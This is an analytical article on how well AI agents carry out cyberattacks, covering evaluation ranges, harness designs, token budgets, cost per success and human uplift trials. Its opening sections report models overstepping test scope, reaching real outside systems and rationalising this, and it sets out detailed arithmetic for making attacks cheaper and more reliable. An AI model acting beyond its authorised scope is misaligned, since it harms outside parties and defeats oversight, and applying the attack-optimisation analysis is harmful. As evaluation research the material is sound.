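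GPT-6 Astra's zeros also don't carry over to other tests. In September 2026, AISI reported that the model overstepped more often in its simulations than earlier OpenAI models, whereas OpenAI's comparison found that it overstepped less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting the model as careful about boundaries while leaving out AISI's findings.

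Claude models reached real outside systems during tests in four incidents. Anthropic researchers later reran the model from points in the records of three of them, changing the evidence available to it. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The model seems to have misread the scope of the exercise, but carelessly, since it had almost never questioned its assumption.

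Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and stronger evidence that they were real made little difference to what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the same evidence, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could draw the right conclusion, but something about pursuing the task kept it from doing so. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and describes the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm as recklessness.

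These experiments also show why a model's own explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as the models had written. It later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone. Changing the evidence and checking whether the behaviour changes is a better test, though it reveals what influences the model's choices more reliably than what the model believes.

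### Does a poor grasp of intent limit attacks?

Overreach does little to hold back an attacker, because an agent that ignores limits has more routes to its objective. Gooding points out that the operator benefits from the agent's initiative while outsiders deal with the consequences. But criminals also have unstated limits, such as not attracting attention and not destroying data they hope to sell, and an agent that misses these could ruin an operation. None of these tests measures how often that happens, because the limits they test protect people other than the operator.

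When a model struggles to fill in the details of a vague task, the main effect is more work for the operator. An operator who knows what they want can name the target, define success and tell the agent not to stop for confirmation. In the Wiz and Irregular experiment, naming one site restored the lost performance. Even without that help, a success cost no more than about $10.

Choosing among leads is harder for the operator to take over, because the operator often doesn't know which lead is good either. A simple alternative is to send an agent to every possible target in turn. If each attempt costs $c$, a share $q$ of the targets have a flaw the agent could exploit, and it succeeds on a share $s$ of those, the average cost per success is

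$$\frac{c}{q\,s}$$

If each attempt costs $2 and half of the attempts on vulnerable targets succeed, a success costs an average of $4 when every target is vulnerable, but $200 when only one in fifty is. A ten-cent check that ruled out nine-tenths of the targets without flaws, and never discarded a vulnerable one, would cut the $200 to about $34. Good choices therefore save far more money when flaws are rare, and the Wiz and Irregular experiment, in which every site had a flaw, probably understates their value. Against a single target whose defenders notice failed attempts, more attempts may not make up for poor choices, however much the attacker spends.

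How much these weaknesses matter also depends on the operator. An expert can notice that an agent is wasting time on a dead end and redirect it with a sentence. Novices may not recognise it, so they gain the most from a model that can work from a broad goal. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability reflects this concern, since a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new attacks on well-protected targets when given only a high-level objective.

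## How much do tools and the software around the model matter?

An attacker who can't get a stronger model can still improve the tools or software around the one they have. Depending on the task and the model, this can make an enormous difference or almost none.

### Better equipment and a live target

The simplest change is to give the agent a better-equipped environment. In an April 2026 experiment, ten models attempted all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and this change raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. The size of the gain is not very surprising, since Yu and colleagues found that in more than half of failed runs, agents relied on programs or files that were missing.

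Reorganising the agent can also help. On the same benchmark, EnIGMA solved 13.5% of the challenges and a later system, D-CIPHER, solved 19.0%. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes the difference to how D-CIPHER divides the work among three agents. But the results come from separate papers, so other differences between the systems may have contributed.

XBOW tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with and without access to the target's source code. The tests use vulnerable versions of open-source web applications, and each agent has 80 actions to find a flaw and demonstrate a working attack. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when the models had only the running application, and 55% fewer when they also had the source code. These reductions are relative, so the absolute gain depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed. If it missed half, a 42% reduction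 means that Mythos Preview missed 29%, a gain of 21 percentage points. If it missed a tenth, the gain is about four points.

Ziegler also reports that when XBOW took away access to either the live site or the source code, losing the live site hurt performance more, even though every flaw in the benchmark is visible in the code. A running site shows how the installed components and settings behave together, and whether a request had the intended effect. An agent that has only the code must get the whole attack right without testing any of it.

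This result fits the goal-and-action hypothesis fairly well. The agent with the code had, in principle, the facts it needed, but it did worse than an agent that could act and correct its mistakes. However, a response from the site is also evidence, and a model has to reason about it to reject a wrong idea. The result therefore shows that trying things helps, but not which ability lets a model benefit from the attempts.

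Other models' performance fell even more than Mythos Preview's when they couldn't reach the live site. Ziegler takes this as further evidence that Mythos Preview's greatest strength is reading code. It may also mean that stronger models depend less on feedback because more of their first guesses are right. Ziegler acknowledges that live access is what XBOW sells.

XBOW also found that more time could make up for a weaker model. Anthropic had said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, XBOW got better accuracy for less money by running a different model longer.

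### A layer between the plan and the commands

An agent benefits from feedback only if it gets far enough to receive it. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested models on simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines, where an attacker must pass through several machines to reach anything valuable. With ordinary command-line access, the models of the time made almost no progress. Between 47% and 90% of what the best of these agents tried was irrelevant to a successful attack, depending on the model and the network. They also got many of the relevant steps wrong, and their records filled up with technical output.

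Incalmo is a layer between the model and the network. The model chooses among a few broad tasks, such as moving to another machine, and conventional software carries them out. Singer and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 with and without Incalmo on 40 networks, making five attempts on each. The agent obtained at least one valuable file or machine in at least one attempt on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 without it. With Incalmo, it succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks. Successful attacks took less than an hour and cost no more than $15.

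The choice of model made much less difference. On a subset of ten networks, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each succeeded in six to nine when using Incalmo. Small, cheap models with Incalmo did better than larger models without it on nine of the ten networks.

In a further experiment, Singer and colleagues replaced the broad tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, similar to those that Incalmo uses to carry out the broad tasks. The models no longer had to write correct commands, yet none of the ten succeeded on any of the ten networks. Incalmo must therefore have helped by reducing the number of decisions the models had to make, as well as by executing them reliably. It also helped by keeping track of the network for the models, but this mattered less. Without this tracking, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

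The layer also supplied knowledge in the form of ready-made attacks on published flaws. Anthropic, which worked on Incalmo with Carnegie Mellon University, acknowledges in an account of an earlier version that the researchers built some of its tools with these scenarios in mind. The layer would therefore probably add less on an unfamiliar network. The networks in these scenarios also had no active defenders.

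### The same networks with standard tools

Anthropic later dropped Incalmo from its own tests on these networks and gave its models only a command line and standard security tools. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model matched or outperformed its predecessors on almost every measure, and succeeded on one type of network where all of them had failed. Anthropic concluded that specialised harnesses become less necessary as models improve.

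The best-known case is a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's report that Sonnet 4.5 stole all of the simulated personal data using standard tools, without the Incalmo toolkit. With the same standard tools, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 misjudged its surroundings and gave up before finding its targets, but it completed the attack with Incalmo. Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. The failure of the 19 smaller actions casts some doubt on whether Sonnet 3.5 had that reasoning, since Incalmo may have supplied some of the strategy.

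Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax network in only two of five attempts, and without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks. The models that Singer and colleagues tested, some from 2024, had each used Incalmo to succeed on at least six of ten similar networks. So on this kind of task, the right harness still improved results more than roughly a year of progress in models did.

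When Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, it recognised a famous flaw and reproduced an existing exploit from memory. The toolkit had previously supplied this knowledge, so the newer model depended less on the harness, though that might not hold for a less familiar flaw.

The leading models have improved a great deal since Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a deliberately simple harness for penetration-testing research, cites reports that a leading model needs little more than a minimal harness for security work. It also cites earlier findings that additional layers help smaller models attack networks of several machines. Together these suggest that a layer like Incalmo now helps most when an attacker can't use the best models.

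### One agent or several

Some harnesses divide the work among several copies of a model. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) compared five arrangements on ten small web services and ten small compiled programs, each with one deliberate flaw. They ran every arrangement with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, for 600 runs in all, and kept the tools, prompts and budget per run the same. A run counted as a success only if the agent named the right type of flaw and a separate check confirmed that the attack worked.

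| Arrangement | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents working separately, with the best result kept | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| A coordinator and a second branch | 51.7% | $0.155 |
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| A coordinator directing specialists | 36.7% | $0.115 |

The agent arrangements differed by up to 27.5 percentage points, while the three models differed by only 4.5, from 47.5% for Claude Opus 4 to 52.0% for Kimi K2. More coordination didn't reliably help, and the single agent was by far the cheapest.

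Success rises roughly with the number of guesses an arrangement can try on the live target, which explains the ranking. The coordinator with specialists tests only its best guess about the flaw, and the voting agents test at most two. The single agent works down its list until something succeeds, and the three separate agents each do the same. As in XBOW's tests, much of the benefit seems to come from trying ideas and seeing what happens, rather than from clever organisation.

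Even so, repeated attempts had limits. Three independent agents succeeded 64.2% of the time, but they would have succeeded 88% of the time if their chance of success had been the same on every target. They must therefore have failed on many of the same targets.

The small difference between models may partly reflect the benchmark's design. Agents exploited two targets in every run and never exploited four others, so nearly a third of the benchmark could not separate one model from another. The programs were also only 15 to 44 lines long, so skill at reading large amounts of code gave a model little advantage. On the four unsolved targets, agents with the source code named the right type of flaw in 49 of 60 runs but never demonstrated an attack. Because every model failed on these targets in every arrangement, the cause may be the shared procedure for testing exploits rather than the models.

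Access to the source code mattered more than how the agents were arranged, raising success from 32.7% to 67.0%. This is compatible with XBOW's result, because David and Gervais always left the live target available, and in such short programs the code nearly reveals the flaw. The source code also reduced the value of extra agents. Three separate agents beat one by 20 percentage points without the code but by only about 7 with it, so more attempts can evidently make up for some missing information.

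*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the harness to see whether different harnesses solve the same security challenges. It concludes that a combination of harnesses is better than any single one. Some of that advantage could come from making more attempts, as it did for the three separate agents, so a fair comparison would give one good harness the same number of attempts.

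O'Connor and Roccia, in *Mythos*, a commentary published by the security training company SANS, go further and argue that the harness matters more than the model. Their strongest example is a paper from April 2026 in which a mid-range open-weight model, running in a purpose-built harness, found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. Like AISLE's tests of small models, this shows that some valuable work doesn't require a leading model. But it doesn't show how much the harness contributed. Measuring that would require running the same model in a plain harness and a leading model in the purpose-built one. O'Connor and Roccia also had no access to the Mythos model when they wrote, so their comparison with it relies on others' reports.

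### Do stronger models gain less from a harness?

Anthropic's experience with Incalmo suggests that tools and the software around the model matter. Programming provides more data on this than hacking does, because far more people have run the same coding tests with different models and harnesses.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on software repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in the worst harness and 53.6% in the best, while scores for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range is narrower partly because models that already solve about three-quarters of the tasks have less room to improve. But moving from the worst harness to the best also eliminated a smaller share of the newer models' failures, 16% compared with 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second range is hard to interpret because it combines Opus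 4 and 4.5, so some of it may reflect differences between the models.

A comparison within one model family also suggests that stronger models gain less from a full-featured harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the full-featured harness OpenCode beat a minimal one by about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Very weak models couldn't use a complicated harness reliably, so models of intermediate strength gained the most.

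On harder tasks, more capable models can gain more from the harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes an experiment by Starace with three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The most capable model gained the most at the harder level, although Starace had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the harness. Hu and colleagues compared ten models and also found that harness gains grew with capability on open-ended work across a whole code repository, but shrank with capability on ordinary repair tasks. An attack on an unfamiliar network is probably more like the open-ended work.

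*It's Not the Capability* (2026) found that stricter harnesses did not consistently help or hurt over 432 runs. A leading chat model did better with a light harness, a leading reasoning model did better with a strict one, and a very small model was about equally stable in all of them. The study tested so few models of each kind that these differences may be specific to those models.

A badly suited harness can also hurt a strong model much more than a well-suited one helps it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three coding harnesses and found that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a task was solved, compared with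 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. All three harnesses suited the work, so switching between them made little difference.

Even when the harness barely affects accuracy, it can change how many tokens a model uses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with almost the same accuracy. An attacker with a fixed token budget could make about twice as many attempts in the first harness, so single-attempt solve rates can miss a practical effect of the harness.

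### Why the evidence points both ways

The earlier arithmetic for exploits whose steps must all work also shows how a harness can help strong models less on some tasks and more on others. If a model gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, and a better harness halves the chance of an error at each step, the chance of completing the attack rises from $p^n$ to

$$\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^n$$

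| Model's success at each step | 10-step attack: plain harness | 10-step attack: better harness | 50-step attack: plain harness | 50-step attack: better harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 61% | 78% |

The middling model gains 25 percentage points on the short attack, while the strongest gains only 5. The strongest model gains the most on the long attack, because the others nearly always fail in either harness. The exact numbers mean little, since real steps vary in difficulty and a good agent can recover from some mistakes. But the pattern matches the coding results reasonably well: a harness adds a lot to tasks at the edge of what a model can do and little to tasks it has almost mastered. As models improve, longer attacks will come within their reach, and harnesses may remain valuable for those.

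Incalmo reduced errors and also combined many small decisions into a few large ones, which makes $n$ smaller in this calculation. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes 0.6% of ten-step attacks but 22% of three-step attacks. This is probably why such weak models gained so much from Incalmo.

Neither hypothesis fits all the evidence well. The reasoning hypothesis fits the shrinking gains on routine coding tasks, but it doesn't explain Incalmo's effect or the gains that the best models made on harder work. The goal-and-action hypothesis fits Incalmo's effect better, but Incalmo also supplied knowledge and did some of the planning, so its success wasn't due to better execution alone. A more informative test would run weak and strong current models on the same long attacks, with separate harnesses that each supply only one kind of help: knowledge, planning or reliable execution.

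### When a better model fits a harness worse

The calculation treats a harness as equally useful to any model with the same skill, which isn't always true. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a fault in Pi, a coding harness whose file-editing tool accepts requests only in a particular format. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to their requests, so Pi rejected them, although the edits themselves were usually correct. Older Claude models didn't do this. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts failed this way.

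The fault appeared only in some long sessions, not when Ronacher gave the model a fresh, simple request. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the record halved how often it occurred. The fault affected one tool in ordinary programming, so it isn't direct evidence of how often an attacking agent would make such mistakes.

Ronacher suspects that training is the cause. Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, uses a simpler editing format and silently repairs many malformed requests. If Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something like it, a model isn't penalized for adding a stray field, and it may adapt so closely to one format that it handles others worse. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the training process is secret. The OpenAI models that Ronacher tested did not show the problem, which suggests that greater capability doesn't inevitably cause it.

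If the explanation is right, a developer's own harness has an advantage beyond its general quality, and a new model may perform below its benchmark scores when an attacker runs it in a home-made harness. The explanation would also help explain why the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another in a survey of 66 model-harness combinations by Li and colleagues, cited in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*.

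Such a mismatch can be easy to fix. When Ronacher turned on a setting that prevents the model from producing fields outside the required format, the errors disappeared. Someone comparing the old and new models in Pi without that setting might have concluded that the new one was worse at editing, even though it usually identified the correct change.

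## What do long attacks demand beyond solving each step?

In a long attack, recovering from mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any error ends the attempt. The agent finishes about 19% of its attempts. If it errs at the same rate but recovers from four in five errors, it finishes about 72%.

In general, if an attack has $n$ steps, the agent makes an error on a share $e$ of them, and it recovers from a share $r$ of its errors, its chance of finishing is

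$$\bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

To recover from an error, an agent must notice it and then repair it. An agent that notices 80% of its errors and repairs 80% of those recovers from only 64% of all its errors, and its chance of finishing the 32 steps is about 56%. In the study by Mamun and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 failed to notice its error and carried on as if it had found a password that it never obtained.

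The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that there is only one route, but real attacks break all three assumptions. If 31 steps almost never fail and the remaining one succeeds a fifth of the time, the agent also finishes about 19% of its attempts, but only improving at the hard step would help much. Errors also tend to cluster, because one wrong belief about a network can spoil several later steps. For the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more attempts without errors, so the formula is too pessimistic. The same is true when the agent can try another route. However, the formula ignores the time and tokens that recovery uses.

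### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test long attacks. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, ending with a full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI ran models as old as GPT-4o on the range, and none finished it until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The Decoder reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance.

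The average number of steps completed provides a rough check on the formula. If every step is equally hard and any unrecovered error ends the attempt, each average corresponds to one success rate per step, and that rate predicts how often the model should finish:

| | Average steps completed | Success rate per step that fits this average | Predicted finishes in 10 attempts | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
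| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 95.3% | About 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 97.6% | 4 or 5 | 3 |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both finished less often than the formula predicts. This would happen if some of the later steps were harder than average, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. The table also shows that a small difference in reliability per step can separate a model that gets halfway from one that sometimes takes over the network. In this simplified picture, Mythos Preview made about half as many unrecovered errors per step as Opus 4.6.

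A larger token budget helped some models on this range much more than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared five models. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

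A long test can also hide a model's abilities. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, which focuses on the computers that control industrial machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial systems, so the failure is no evidence that it was bad at attacking them.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has a deliberately weak route for the agent to find. AISI left such a route out of its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin, AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the network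 without human help:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it. A fair comparison would use the time human attackers take to break into the same network.

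GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do this about one time in twenty. Even that rate would be impressive for a 32-step attack, because it would mean an unrecovered error on fewer than one step in a hundred.

GPT-6.2 Astra was about as reliable as GPT-6 Astra on this range and much faster. Dividing the median cost by the median time gives $10 to $11 an hour for both, so GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have been cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the gap in underlying ability may be smaller than it appears.

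The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before and called it "original and experimental security research". The models had no internet access, so they could not look up a published method or download a missing program.

### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding, so an agent could experiment for 42 hours without anyone shutting it out. The result is strong evidence that the models can find and complete a long attack, but it doesn't show whether they could avoid detection.

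The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. So the models had less to explore, but they couldn't trick an employee or use an account that someone had left exposed in the cloud.

A configuration error is harder to discount because it let the models reach more of the company's internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) also reports the error. Getting into a well-defended network from outside can be the hardest stage of an attack, and a model that excels at the later stages may still fail at it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

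The error also matters for OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, which AISI says its results support. OpenAI defines two ways to reach that threshold. One is to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, which Zero Energy did not test. The other is to carry out a new attack given only a high-level goal. The result is good evidence that the models can do most of this, but weaker evidence that they could start such an attack from outside the network.

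AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for these models' ability inside a network like this one, since AISI did not try every prompt, harness or budget that might have improved their performance. But the models might do worse against a company with security staff on duty, or if they had to start outside the network.

### Larger budgets

Until late 2025, giving an agent more tokens seldom changed its score much. Most models soon stopped making progress, which AISI attributes to trouble tracking the situation, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. AISI and Irregular then tested newer and older models on their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than usual, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of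 budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to succeed half the time. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would badly underestimate this model, but finding its limit would require rapidly increasing numbers of tokens.

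The logarithmic pattern partly reflects the choice of tasks. It arises when tasks vary widely in how much work they need, so that about as many successes come between 5 and 10 million tokens as between 10 and 20 million. If every task needed about 5 million tokens, successes would jump suddenly at that point instead. The pattern therefore doesn't predict how a model will do on a particular network.

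McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models solved more of the tasks, especially the hard ones, and succeeded more reliably on tasks they could solve. They also needed fewer tokens per solution, though this improvement was less consistent in the other fields the study covered.

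Long attempts also depend on the harness. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's harness periodically replaces older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes. If the summary leaves out a password or a failed approach, the agent may waste hours rediscovering it. AISI can't say exactly how much of the benefit came from the harness rather than the models. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of harness, so at least part of the ability to use a large budget comes from the model.

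### What a success costs

A higher success rate isn't always worth the extra tokens. Irregular proposes judging the tradeoff by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

AISI's example can be turned into dollars. In its study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Suppose that cost is proportional to the token limit, and that the success rate follows the logarithmic trend between AISI's two figures:

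| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 | $11 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

The largest budget gives the highest success rate but also the highest cost per success. Very small budgets are wasteful too, because almost every attempt fails. On this trend, the success rate falls to zero at about 1 million tokens, and the cost per success is lowest, at roughly $7, with a budget of about 3 million. AISI and Irregular also found in their real data that the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose. They had expected the rise, because beyond some point extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

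Many short attempts can't always replace one long attempt. An attacker with 50 million tokens could make one long attempt or 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But the 5% is an average over many tasks, and repeating short attempts doesn't help with tasks that the model can't solve within 2 million tokens. AISI's models solved some tasks only after 10 million tokens, which suggests that some attacks need a long, unbroken effort.

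McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. They did this only on tasks outside security, and the results depended on the kind of task:

| Tasks | One long attempt | At least one success in ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
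| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Splitting the budget across several attempts helped a lot on questions that a model can answer without tools. It helped much less when the model had to build on its own earlier work, and only once the total budget was large enough to give each attempt a reasonable length. Newer models generally gained less from splitting than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with a single long attempt. A network attack is more like TerminalBench than an exam, because each machine the agent takes over changes what it can do next. Cost per success at a small budget therefore probably overstates the value of repeated short attempts for long attacks.

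When every attempt succeeds, the cost per success is the average cost of an attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, that is probably near the median of $168. These figures cover only the use of the model, not the operator's time or the losses from being caught, which could be far higher on a network with active defenders.

### Reasoning, persistence and recovery

A long attack tests reasoning, persistence and recovery together, and the final score doesn't show which of them determined the result. The Astra models' work on Zero Energy needed all three. Forming a hypothesis about an unfamiliar network and choosing an experiment to test it are clearly reasoning. Repairing a broken tool is recovery, but it also takes reasoning to work out why the tool broke. The models also needed persistence, since neither of the other abilities would have helped if they had given up after an hour.

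It is equally hard to tell why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. It had scored 94% on Irregular's isolated network-attack tasks, so it was apparently good at many of the individual steps. It may have been unable to find an original way through a network with no planted route, which would be a failure of reasoning. But small weaknesses could also explain much of the result. A model that gets each step right 94% of the time and never recovers from an error would finish a 32-step attack in only about 14% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same isolated tasks, a small difference that compounds when an attack requires dozens of such steps in a row.

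The budget results favour the goal-and-action hypothesis in one respect. Extra tokens would not help a model that lacked an essential idea and had no way to work it out. Recent models keep solving more tasks as the budget grows, so many of their failures at small budgets were not firm limits on what they could understand. However, a model can use the extra tokens for thinking as well as acting, so a late success may come from repairing a sound plan or from an insight that took 40 million tokens to reach.

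Persistence helps little unless the model can come up with new approaches. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. More than nine in ten of the unsuccessful attempts ended this way, with tokens left over, because the model had run out of different things to try. Yu and colleagues similarly found that hacking agents in two-thirds of unsuccessful runs repeated an approach that had already failed.

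Recovery depends heavily on whether the agent can tell that it has made a mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't. This feedback made less difference on the software and command-line tasks, where a model can run its work and see what happens. Capture-the-flag tasks provide an unusually clear signal of success, and in AISI's cyber tests the models also learned whether they had completed the task. An attacker on a real network can see some results, such as whether a login worked, but often can't see others, such as whether an alarm has gone off. Models may therefore recover less often in real attacks than in these tests.

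Evaluators could measure the parts of the chain separately by starting an agent at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, with everything it would have obtained by then, and recording how often it completes that step. They could also introduce a repairable fault, such as a broken tool or an expired password, and record whether the agent notices it and whether it fixes it. If a model did well on both tests but still failed the full attack, the likely causes would be losing track of earlier findings or choosing a poor route. AISI plans to test Zero Energy from outside the network and from an existing foothold, a small version of the first test that will show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

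## What do human trials and real attacks show?

Most tests of agents leave out the person who would use them. Researchers can measure uplift, the improvement AI makes to people's abilities, by giving AI to some people but not others and comparing how far each group gets. Real attacks provide a second kind of evidence. They involve real defenders and unprepared targets, but only some of them become known.

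### RAND's trial of people with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technically skilled people below expert level. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Participants had eight hours to attempt three simulated attacks, each a chain of questions leading to a final objective.

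Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI seemed to help novices more than technical participants:

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge with AI, compared with those who did so without it | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

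Neither the differences in speed nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant, but AI may still have had an effect. Suppose 48% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 30% of 40 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the result would be consistent with AI slightly hindering novices or helping them a great deal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points, researchers would need about 110 novices in each group, which is more than RAND had in its whole trial. The harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because when almost everyone fails a challenge, the results can't show whether AI brought them closer to solving it.

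AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but didn't make them much better at every later step. The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured what people could get from models with safeguards on, which is less than the models could do.

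### The same challenges, given to an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. By the time RAND published its trial in May 2026, agents could already solve the challenges that almost all of its participants had failed to solve.

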